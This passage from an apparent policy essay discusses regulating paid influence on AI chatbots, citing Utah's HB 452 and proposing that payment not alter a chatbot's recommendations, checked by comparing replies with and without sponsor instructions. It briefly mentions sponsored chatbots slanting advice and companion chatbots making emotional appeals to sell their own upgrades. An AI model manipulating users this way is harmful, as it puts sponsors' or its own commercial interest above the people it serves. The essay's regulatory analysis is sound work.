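HB 452, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), already takes a small step in this direction. It gives suppliers a defence to some charges under the state's laws on licensed occupations if they file and follow a written safety policy. The policy must describe how the supplier puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement or profit. But the defence is optional and does not excuse violations of the advertising rules.

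The objection is that "the user's interest" is too vague to enforce fairly. Pearlby might help one person enjoy the wedding and make another more self-conscious, and a court could not easily predict which. Cautious operators might refuse to recommend anything in personal conversations, while bold ones might write a policy that sounds loyal to users and carry on as before.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this difficulty. The law could forbid operators to let payment change what the chatbot recommends or how warmly, so courts would not have to decide what is good for each user. Regulators could then require operators to compare replies with and without the sponsor's instructions and hand over the results. This comparison would reveal a sponsor's influence on advice about Pearlby, but not a companion chatbot's emotional appeals to buy its own upgrade. Those would need a separate rule like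 California's and Washington's, but extended to adults.
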